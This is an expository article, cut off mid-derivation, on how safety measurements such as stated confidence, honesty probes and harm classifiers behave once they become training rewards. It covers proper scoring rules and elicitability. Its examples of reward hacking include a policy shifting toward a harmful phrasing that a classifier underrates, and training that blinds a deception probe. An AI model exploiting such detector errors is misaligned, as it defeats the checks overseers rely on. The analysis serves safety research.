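# When a safety measurement becomes a training objective

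## Measurements, training rewards and proper scoring rules

A safety measurement is a number that AI developers read as a sign of some safety property of a model, such as honesty. They may use it to compare two models or to decide whether one is fit for release. They may also train a model to improve the number, which is tempting because a model that scores badly needs to change somehow and the number is already available. The measurement then becomes a training objective, the quantity that training changes the model to increase (a reward) or decrease (a loss). After that, a good score may no longer mean what it meant before. Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did, and their work led to the theory of proper scoring rules, which solves one version of it exactly. It is therefore important to know which AI measurements fall under that version.

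A language model's stated confidence is one such measurement. The model answers a question and gives a probability that the answer is right. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a coding agent that states 92% confidence in a change before committing it and a medical system that puts the probability of malignancy at 0.73 before recommending a biopsy. The probability is a report, meaning a statement by the model that someone can later score against the ground truth, here the test or biopsy results.

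An honesty probe reads a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns these activations into a score for a property such as deception. To build one, researchers collect activations from statements they know to be honest and statements they know to be deceptive, then fit the weights that best separate the two sets.

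A harm classifier is a separate model that estimates, from a prompt and a response, how likely the response is to be harmful. Like a probe, it learns from labelled examples. Both are detectors, and neither uses statements that the model being measured makes about itself.

### How a score becomes a reward

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns probabilities to possible responses $a$ and samples one of them. The model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $a$ given prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, some procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the responses with higher rewards more probable. The procedure only has to return a number, so a developer can use almost any existing measurement as the reward.

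Researchers have trained models on evaluation metrics for years. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that evaluation metrics and reward models both score the quality of generated text, and that researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work. Earlier translation and summarisation systems were trained directly on metrics that counted word overlap with a reference text. Some of them learned to produce non-fluent text that scored well, an example of reward hacking.

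Where developers have no formula for what they want, they can learn a reward from preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to assign numbers $R$ such that the probability of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))})$, a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, a lead of two points to 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe that Lovén and colleagues summarise, trains the policy against this reward model and adds a KL penalty: a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The full objective is

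$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for it has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response whose reward is half a point above another's gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 148. The penalty slows the drift towards high-scoring responses, and it does so without any information about whether the scores are right.

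Suppose a probe for detecting deception scores 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and its users flag every answer above some cutoff. If they catch 80 of the deceptive answers and also flag 45 of the 900 honest ones, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%. Even so, 36% of the 125 flagged answers are honest, because honest answers are so much more common. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that orders every such pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

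AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score the probe produces would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a cutoff fixed at 0.5 would then flag nothing. If the scores had been correct probabilities before, they would now be too low, and about 80% of the answers scored 0.4 would be deceptive. A detector's ranking, threshold and calibration can therefore fail separately. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, lets a user calculate the threshold instead of finding it by trial. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for a calibrated classifier, which sets the cutoff at the loss from a false positive divided by the combined loss from one false positive and one false negative. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the cutoff should be 0.8.

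### Goodhart's law, and the two questions inside it

The worry about training on measurements is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, traces the most quoted wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model evaluation and safety mechanisms fail, applies the saying to both benchmarks and reward models, and cites a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that sorts such failures into four modes. Formal versions exist, but the saying itself has no conditions and is false if taken literally, because a strictly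 proper scoring rule remains a good measure when it becomes a target.

The saying also treats two questions as one, though they can have different answers. The first is whether the policy that maximises the score has the property. The second is whether anyone can still use the score after training to tell good policies from bad ones.

Training against a safety measurement can improve a model but stop the measurement from working. Suppose a developer trains a model against a deception probe, and the model becomes honest on nearly everything. All its answers now score close to zero, including the few that are still deceptive, so the probe no longer helps anyone find them. A measurement can also keep working even though it is a bad training objective. Suppose a harm classifier gives its best score to harmful text in an obscure cipher. The policy that maximises the score writes in that cipher,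 but after a short training run in which no cipher text turns up, the classifier could still rank the resulting policies correctly. A developer who only wants a better model cares mainly about whether training on the score produces one, while anyone who has to decide on release from the score needs it to still work after training.

### Scores that reward the truth

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters knew the formula their superiors used to judge them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster in that position may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a formula that could not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction, and showed that one exists if forecasts are expressed as probabilities.

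Let $y$ be 1 if a claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and let $r$ be the reported probability that it is true. A scoring rule assigns a loss $S(r,y)$ to each combination of report and outcome. Let $p$ be the probability that the reporter actually assigns to the claim. A language model's "belief" may be hard to pin down, so for a model $p$ can stand for the frequency with which such claims are true given all the information the report can depend on. The scoring rule is proper if, for every $p$, no report has a lower expected loss than $r = p$, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956.

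Brier's score, for a yes-or-no claim, is the squared difference $(r-y)^2$. (The 1950 formula sums over both outcomes and so gives twice this value.) With probability $p$ the loss is $(1-r)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $r^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so the truth is the unique best report, which completes the proof. A false report increases the expected penalty by its squared distance from the truth. If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of certainty.

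Absolute error, $|r-y|$, looks just as reasonable but behaves quite differently. Its expected value is $p(1-r) + (1-p)r$, which at $p = 0.7$ is $0.7 - 0.4r$ and so falls steadily until $r = 1$. The expected error is 0.42 for a truthful report and 0.30 for a claim of certainty, so a model trained on absolute error learns to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Adding a model's stated confidence to its reward when it is right and subtracting it when it is wrong creates the same incentive. The expected reward is then $r(2p-1)$, which differs from minus the expected absolute error only by a term that the report cannot affect. Absolute error is still useful for estimating a median, but the median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 is 1. Elicitability concerns which features of a distribution a loss can target at all.

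| Report when $p = 0.7$ | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute error | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The last column shows the logarithmic score, the other common strictly proper rule. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the actual outcome, which is $-\log r$ if the claim is true and $-\log(1-r)$ if it is false. The loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the reporter was certain. Silva Filho and colleagues note that this loss, called cross-entropy, is the usual training loss for neural-network classifiers. Language models also learn to predict the next piece of text by minimising it.

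Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If a report scores 1 when it falls on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, then at $p = 0.7$ every report above 0.5 earns the highest possible average score, 0.7. Reporting 0.99 therefore scores as well as truthfully reporting 0.7, and training on accuracy alone doesn't stop other pressures from distorting stated confidence.

Small changes to a proper score can make it improper. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant keeps it proper, as does adding a term that depends only on the outcome. Meteorologists often divide a score by the performance of a reference forecast to make scores comparable across places and seasons. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier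 skill score, the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### The convex function behind every proper score

The squared and logarithmic rules belong to a single family, and one picture accounts for all of it. Switch for a moment from losses to rewards. Draw any convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that never bends downwards. A report $r$ picks out the tangent line to the curve at $r$. Pay the reporter the height of that line at 1 if the claim proves true, and its height at 0 if it proves false:

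$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r).$$

A reporter who believes the probability is $p$ then expects a score of $G(r) + (p-r)\,G'(r)$, the height of the chosen line at the point $p$. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the expected score never exceeds $G(p)$, and reporting $r = p$ attains this maximum. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report attains it. Choosing $G(r) = -r(1-r)$ gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and $G(r) = r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$ gives the logarithmic score.

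Conversely, every proper score comes from a convex function, apart from some technical conditions on infinite values. For a fixed report, expected reward is a straight-line function of $p$. The best expected reward available at each $p$ is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex, and this envelope is $G$. McCarthy stated the result for finitely many outcomes, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it for general outcome spaces. A training reward that scores reports but doesn't come from a convex function will therefore sometimes give a false report a higher expected reward than the truth.

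The expected penalty for a misreport is the gap between the curve and the tangent line, and it varies a great deal among proper scores. Mark Schervish's 1989 version of the theorem shows why. A user might trust an answer only when the reported probability exceeds a cutoff $q$, set by the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Every proper score amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all values of $q$. The Brier score weights every cutoff equally, while the logarithmic score gives cutoff $q$ a weight of $1/(q(1-q))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. If a model is right 99% of the time on some class of question but reports 99.99%, the exaggeration adds about 0.0001 to its expected squared loss and about 0.036 to its expected logarithmic loss. Honest reporting gets the better expected score under both rules, but a difference of 0.0001 might well be lost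 in the noise of a training run. Where rare failures matter most, a developer has reason to check the size of the penalty in the relevant range as well as whether the score is strictly proper.

The choice of proper score also affects comparisons between models. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Proper scores are only guaranteed to agree that a perfect forecaster is best. Since every trained model is imperfect, a model that does better under a proper score is always better for some particular weighting of decisions.

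### Calibration and refinement

A low Brier score combines two achievements. Group a model's claims by their stated probability $r$, and let $c$ be the fraction of claims in each group that turn out true. Within a group, the identity from the proof applies with $c$ in the place of $p$. Averaging over groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(1-c)\big].$$

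The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero when each probability the model gives matches the share of those claims that are true. For example, 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability must be true. The second is the refinement loss, which is small when claims given the same probability are nearly all true or nearly all false.

Three hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 questions and each get 700 right. The first states 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, so its Brier score of 0.21 is all refinement loss. The second states 90% confidence in 750 answers, of which 675 are right, and 10% in the other 250, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09. A calibration measure cannot distinguish these two models, although only the second helps a user decide which answers to trust. The third divides its answers into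 the same two groups as the second but states 99% and 1% confidence. This overconfidence adds 0.0081 to the Brier score, for a total of about 0.098, which is still less than half the first model's score. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

Calibration loss is also easier to repair afterwards than refinement loss. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example of ten cases in three classes, with a Brier score of 0.71 made up of 0.19 calibration loss and 0.52 refinement loss. Replacing each stated probability vector with the frequencies observed for it could remove the 0.19 entirely. No such replacement can reduce the 0.52, because cases that shared a vector before still share one afterwards. Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008)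 that every strictly proper score, not just squared error, divides in a corresponding way.

Looking only at the calibration part of a score can lead to worse predictions. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities of image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had recommended in 2022 because it did best on a calibration error metric. The method replaces each class's probability with a binned frequency and skips the usual step of making the probabilities sum to one. Averaged over seven classifiers on a ten-class image dataset, it cut the calibration component of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009, but the whole score worsened from 0.78 to 1.83 (both in hundredths) and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. These figures measure calibration separately for each class. Under a stricter definition,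 which considers all the class probabilities together, most of the harm from not making them sum to one counts as miscalibration, so whether calibration improved depends on the definition. The harm in this case came from choosing a method by its calibration error, without training any model on that error.

### Who makes the report

For a model's stated confidence, the theory answers both questions about Goodhart's law favourably. Let the training loss be the Brier score of the model's own reports:

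$$\text{minimise over the policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(r_\pi - y)^2\big].$$

On a fixed set of claims, the policy that scores best reports the true probabilities. The score also keeps its meaning after training because it is computed from the outcome $y$. On new questions, it still equals an unavoidable term plus the average squared distance between the reports and the true probabilities, however training has changed the model. This guarantee holds only if nothing else in the reward depends on the report and someone can find out $y$. If another model's verdict replaces $y$, the best report is the probability of a favourable verdict.

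Probes and harm classifiers also have a connection with proper scoring rules, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it. Developers commonly fit them by minimising logarithmic loss on labelled examples. The Bradley–Terry reward model learns from people's choices in the same way. But in that fitting stage the detector is the reporter. It issues a probability $D(a)$ that response $a$ is harmful, and the label is the outcome that scores it. When the developer then trains a policy against the finished detector, the objective is

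$$\text{minimise over the policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[D(a)\big].$$

The policy's reward does not include $y$, the label for whether the response is in fact harmful. The detector judges the policy, which makes no report of its own. Lovén and colleagues make the same distinction between an agent whose confidence is scored against ground truth and strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a better decision from a classifier. A strictly proper loss makes honesty the best strategy for the party whose report it scores, but it gives the party being judged no reason to be harmless or truthful.

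A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review covers forecasts that depend on an input. Under a strictly proper loss, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the forecast matches the true conditional probability for almost every input, where "almost every" refers to the distribution that supplied the inputs. For a harm classifier $D$, those inputs are the responses in its fitting data. The guarantee does not extend to responses that hardly ever occur there, where $D$ can take nearly any value while barely changing the expected loss. If $D(a)$ is the true probability of harm plus an error $e(a)$, a policy can lower $D$ just as effectively by moving to responses where $e$ is very negative as by becoming less harmful.

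An invented example shows how little error this takes. Suppose a policy earns 1 for complying with a dangerous request and 0 for refusing, minus the classifier's harm score. Refusals score 0.01 and ordinary harmful answers score 0.8, both correct. One odd phrasing of the harmful answer is just as harmful but scores 0.02. The reference model produces it once in 10,000 responses and otherwise refuses and complies equally often. On the reference model's responses, the mistake adds about 0.00006 to the classifier's expected squared loss, too little for most validation tests to detect. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the odd phrasing 30% of responses when $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.9% when $\beta = 0.05$.

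Training can also make an honesty probe less accurate by changing how the model computes the activations the probe works on. A pattern of activations that went with honest statements when researchers fitted the probe may later go with deceptive ones, so the probe's probabilities can be wrong even for patterns that were common in its fitting data. A harm classifier is less exposed to this problem because it works on text, and the same text is roughly as harmful whichever version of the model wrote it. Training the policy mainly changes which texts the model produces.

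## Which quantities can be rewarded truthfully

Many safety questions concern a quantity rather than the probability of a yes-or-no claim. A developer might want a coding agent to forecast how many users a faulty change would affect, or how much damage an automated action could do. The outcome $Y$ has a distribution of possible values, and a single reported number can describe only one feature of that distribution, such as the mean, the median or the average of the worst cases. A reward can make truthful reporting the best strategy for only some of these features.

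*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows what goes wrong when nobody specifies which feature of the distribution a forecaster should report. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean for the next day. An "optimist" always reports 5 and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Under squared error the statistician wins, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist wins, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. If the absolute error is divided by the forecast, the optimist wins. The statistician knows more than either rival but loses to the pessimist under absolute error because that score rewards reporting the median, which for these skewed values is less than half the mean.

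### Matching the loss to the quantity

A property $T$ assigns a number $T(F)$ to each probability distribution $F$. A loss $L(r,y)$ compares the report $r$ with the outcome $y$, and it elicits the property if the true value is always the unique best report:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\big[L(T(F),Y)\big] < \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\big[L(r,Y)\big] \quad\text{for every } r \neq T(F),$$

for every distribution $F$ under consideration. A property is elicitable if some loss elicits it. The probability of a yes-or-no claim is a special case, since it is the mean of an outcome that equals 1 or 0, and strictly proper scoring rules are the losses that elicit it. Calibration describes a batch of reports, not the distribution of one outcome, so it isn't a property in this sense.

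Squared loss elicits the mean for the same reason that the Brier score is strictly proper. If $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$, the expected loss of reporting $r$ is $(r-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y)$, which is smallest when $r=\mu$. Savage showed that, under smoothness conditions, every loss that elicits the mean comes from a convex curve, as proper scores for probabilities do. Squared loss needs a finite variance, which the damage from rare disasters may not have. Brehmer (2017) proves in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that other losses in Savage's family need only a finite mean.

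A quantile needs a lopsided loss. The $\alpha$-quantile is the number that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, and the pinball loss charges $\alpha$ for each unit by which the report is too low and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it is too high. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that $Y$ is at most $r$. Raising the report slightly costs $1-\alpha$ per unit with probability $F(r)$ and saves $\alpha$ per unit the rest of the time, so the expected loss changes at the rate

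$$(1-\alpha)F(r) - \alpha\,(1-F(r)) = F(r) - \alpha.$$

It falls until $F(r)$ reaches $\alpha$ and rises afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, and the best report is a level that the outcome exceeds only 10% of the time. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half the absolute error, and hence the median. (If a distribution has several $\alpha$-quantiles, they all tie for best.)

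Kent Osband worked out much of the general theory in a 1985 doctoral thesis, and Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting then brought the idea to forecasters and advised anyone who asks for a single number to either announce the loss in advance or name an elicitable property and use a loss that fits it.

### The convex level set theorem

Osband's thesis also gives a simple test that many familiar quantities fail. If a property is elicitable and has the same value $t$ for two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$, then it also has the value $t$ for every mixture of them. In a mixture, the toss of a coin, possibly a biased one, decides which distribution the outcome comes from. The set of distributions that share a value, called a level set, must therefore be convex.

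The proof takes a few lines. Suppose $L$ elicits $T$, and let $F_p$ be the mixture that draws from $F_1$ with probability $p$ and from $F_0$ otherwise. For any report $r$, the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F_p}[L(r,Y)] = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{F_0}[L(r,Y)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{F_1}[L(r,Y)].$$

The report $t$ uniquely minimizes both expectations on the right, so it is also the unique best report under the mixture. Since $L$ elicits $T$, the value of $T$ at the mixture must be $t$.

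Variance cannot be rewarded truthfully. An outcome certain to be 0 or certain to be 1 has variance 0, but a fair coin toss between the two has variance 0.25. Any loss that makes 0 the best report in both certain cases also makes 0 the best report for the coin toss. A model trained on such a loss to state its uncertainty would report zero variance when a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain.

Expected shortfall cannot be rewarded truthfully either, and this matters more for safety. It is the average outcome within some worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%, and is also called conditional value at risk in finance. It is useful for measuring rare but severe harm because the mean can look small when harmless cases vastly outnumber catastrophes, and a quantile doesn't reflect how bad things get beyond its cutoff. If 0.5% of an agent's actions cause damage, the 99% quantile of damage is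 zero however large the damage is, while the expected shortfall over the worst 1% is half the average size of a damaging incident.

Consider the worst half of cases, which keeps the arithmetic short. Harm that always equals 1 has an expected shortfall of 1. Harm that equals 2 with probability 0.25 and is otherwise 0 also has an expected shortfall of 1, because its worst half consists equally of 2s and 0s. Their even mixture gives 2 with probability 0.125, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its worst half contains all the 2s and enough 1s to make up the rest, so the average is

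$$\frac{0.125\times 2 + 0.375\times 1}{0.5} = 1.25.$$

No loss can therefore elicit expected shortfall from a single report. Gneiting's proof uses a pair of distributions of much the same kind.

Mixtures are common, because anyone who is unsure which of two situations they are in faces one. The variance or expected shortfall of a mixture is never below the average of its components' values, so any error is an understatement. A loss that rewards the right answer in each of two equally risky situations will reward a reporter who can't tell them apart for understating the risk, unless the mixture is no riskier than its components.

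Convex level sets don't guarantee that a property is elicitable. The peak of a continuous density has them, yet no loss elicits it across a rich enough set of distributions. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, proved that convex level sets are sufficient if the property varies continuously with the distribution and small changes to the distribution can always move its value both up and down. They also point out that the elicitable properties are exactly those that an algorithm can learn to predict from an input by minimising average loss over data. For outcomes with finitely many possible values, Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018), in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties*, showed that every elicitable real-valued property has a convex loss, which makes training easier.

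### Asking for more than one number

A developer who wants the variance can ask for the mean as well. The mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$ are both elicitable, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. The theorem does not rule this out, because it now applies to the mean and variance as a pair, and mixing two distributions with the same mean and variance leaves both unchanged. A distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 have the same variance but different means, so they are no longer in the same level set.

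Expected shortfall is harder, since it has no such formula in terms of a fixed set of means. Whether a partner could rescue it was an open problem until Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with value at risk, the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin. Their result refuted a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash, who then generalised it. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, start from any loss $\ell(a,y)$ that a reporter could minimise by choosing $a$, and ask the reporter for a second number $r$, the loss it expects from that choice. The combined score, which the reporter wants to keep low, is

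$$H(r) + h(r)\,\big(\ell(a,y) - r\big),$$

where $h$ is any positive, strictly decreasing function and $H$ is a function whose slope is $h$.

Let $m$ be the true expected value of $\ell(a,Y)$ for the chosen $a$. The expected score is $H(r) + h(r)(m-r)$, and its slope in $r$ is $h'(r)(m-r)$. Because $h$ is decreasing, the slope is negative when $r$ is below $m$ and positive when $r$ is above it, so the truthful forecast $r = m$ minimizes the expected score whatever $a$ is. That minimum is $H(m)$, which increases with $m$, so the reporter also does best by choosing the $a$ with the smallest expected loss.

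If $\ell$ is squared error, the best $a$ is the mean and the loss it leaves is the variance. For expected shortfall over the worst fraction $q$ of cases, the right choice is

$$\ell(a,y) = a + \tfrac{1}{q}\max(y-a,\,0).$$

Its expected value is smallest when $a$ is the value at risk, and that minimum is the expected shortfall. In the mixture above, $q = 0.5$ and the value at risk is 1, so the formula correctly gives $1 + 2\times 0.125 = 1.25$. With $h(r) = e^{-r}$ and $H(r) = -e^{-r}$, the truthful pair (1, 1.25) has an expected score of −0.287. The pair (1, 1), which understates the shortfall, has a higher, and therefore worse, expected score of −0.276.

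The same construction covers a language model that answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be wrong. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best $a$ is the most probable answer, and $r$ is the probability that it is wrong. Taking $h(r) = 2(1-r)$ and $H(r) = 2r - r^2$ reduces the score to

$$\ell + (r-\ell)^2,$$

which is one point for a wrong answer plus the Brier score of the stated error probability. The Brier score would not be enough by itself if the model chooses its own answers, because it could give an obviously wrong answer, state that it is certainly wrong and get a perfect score.

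Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under regularity conditions, no strictly truthful joint score for value at risk and expected shortfall splits into one part for each. A poor estimate of value at risk therefore affects the score for the accompanying expected shortfall, so a developer cannot grade the shortfall separately. The proof of joint elicitability also requires the value at risk to be unique.

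### How many numbers a quantity needs

The elicitation complexity of a quantity is the smallest number of reported values that some loss can elicit together and from which the quantity can be calculated. Frongillo and Kash adapted this idea from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham. Without a further restriction, every quantity would have complexity 1, because one real number can encode an entire distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only identifiable reports, which means that some function of the report and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, this function is the report minus the outcome. The table gives their results for distributions that can vary freely enough.

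| Quantity | Elicitable by itself? | Numbers to report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or one quantile | Yes | 1 |
| Square of the mean, if outcomes can be positive or negative | No | 1 |
| Variance | No | 2 |
| Expected shortfall at one level | No | 2 |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at $k$ levels | No | $k+1$ |
| Shannon entropy, with $n$ possible outcomes | No | $n-1$ |

The square of the mean fails the mixture test, since an outcome certain to be 1 and an outcome certain to be −1 both have the value 1, while their even mixture has the value 0. A user can still get it from one reported number by asking for the mean and squaring it, so failing the test may add only a line of arithmetic. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome also fails the test, but the user can compute it from the mean $p$ as $p(1-p)$.

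Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is, has the highest complexity in the table. Eliciting it truthfully takes as many numbers as eliciting the whole distribution, which is $n-1$ for $n$ possible outcomes. A developer who wants to reward truthful reports of entropy over 1,000 possible answers therefore has to elicit 999 numbers. For a neural network, the complexity is the number of outputs the network needs so that minimising an average loss can recover the quantity.

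### Scoring a report against several outcomes

A developer who can observe the same situation more than once has another option. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, study losses that compare one report with several independent outcomes from the same distribution. For two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, half the squared difference has an expected value equal to the variance, so the loss

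$$\big(r - \tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\big)^2$$

elicits the variance by itself, for the same reason that squared loss elicits any mean. In the coin-toss example the two outcomes differ half the time, which makes the average half-squared difference 0.25.

The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the loss uses two independent draws from the mixture. Each draw needs its own coin toss, so the outcomes can differ, whereas a single toss for both would always give a matching pair. With separate tosses, the expected loss is no longer a weighted average of the expected losses in the two certain cases.

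A second observation can greatly reduce how many numbers a report needs. The probability that two independent draws coincide, another measure of spread, requires $n-1$ numbers with a single observation, as entropy does. With two observations it requires one, since the developer can score the report against whether the draws match. More complicated quantities need more observations. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show, for example, that two are too few to elicit the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, from a single report.

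These losses suit a model's forecasts about its own sampled answers, because a developer can run the same prompt twice. Most consequences of deploying a model happen only once, but similar cases can sometimes replace repetitions if their distributions are nearly the same. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give an example in which fitting the variance directly from neighbouring data points works much better than fitting two moments and combining them.

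### Testing banks' estimates of their worst losses

Bank regulation is a practical test of how much non-elicitability matters. Banks estimate how much they could lose on their trading positions, and regulators check the estimates against what happens, a procedure called backtesting. This is straightforward for value at risk, because the regulator can count the days when losses exceed the estimate. If a bank's 99% estimates are right, that should happen on about one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a 250-day trading year.

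The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. Critics then used Gneiting's result to argue against the decision. Gneiting had written that, without a suitable loss function, it was unclear how to assess and compare forecasts of expected shortfall, and the critics concluded that regulators could not backtest it. Acerbi and Székely, in *Back-testing expected shortfall* (2014), replied with three tests that they found more powerful than the Basel test for value at risk. They argued that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for judging whether a given model is valid, so it is irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory standard.

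Gneiting came to accept part of this. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree that elicitability is not relevant to testing whether a bank's estimates are correct, but they argue that such a test checks too little. In their simulation, daily returns vary around a mean that changes from day to day. One method estimates risk using each day's mean, and the other uses only the long-run distribution of returns. Both are correct given the information they use. When the bank used the better-informed method, traditional and comparative tests clearly passed it in 87% to 94% of runs. When the bank used the cruder method and the regulator's standard method was better informed, the traditional tests still tended to accept the bank's method. Similarly, a forecaster who answers 70% to every question can pass a calibration check. To detect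 that the bank's method is worse, the regulator has to compare the two methods with a loss that rewards truthful reports, which for expected shortfall means scoring it jointly with value at risk.

Validation partly has the same problem. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Székely, 2017) proposes a formal definition under which a statistic is backtestable only if there is a function of the reported statistic and the outcome alone that averages zero when the report is correct and moves steadily in one direction as the report rises. Variance and expected shortfall have no such function, again because of mixtures. If the function averages zero at a report of 1 for both of the harm distributions above, it also averages zero at that report for their mixture, where the correct report is 1.25. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) name this lack, together with non-elicitability, as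 the main reason why direct backtests of expected shortfall are difficult, and note that most proposed tests work indirectly, for instance from forecasts of the whole tail. Acerbi and Székely acknowledged in a white paper that their original tests generally require more stored information. Regulators can therefore check expected shortfall, but they need more than the reported shortfall and the loss that followed.

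The dispute distinguishes estimating a number from rewarding reports of it, two uses that AI developers can also confuse. A developer who has graded 10,000 of a model's responses for severity of harm can average the worst 100 to estimate expected shortfall over the worst 1%. This is a sound diagnostic that involves no report by the model. If the developer instead asks the model before each task for its expected shortfall as a single number, and scores that number against the harm that follows, the developer cannot expect truthful reporting to be the model's best strategy. The model would also have to report the value at risk, and the developer would have to score the two numbers together.

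### Truthful reports and harmful policies

Non-elicitability does not stop a developer from training a model to have a low expected shortfall. The formula from the joint score turns into a training objective if the policy $\pi$ determines the distribution of harm $Y$:

$$\text{minimise over } \pi \text{ and } a:\quad \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi}\Big[a + \tfrac{1}{q}\max(Y-a,\,0)\Big].$$

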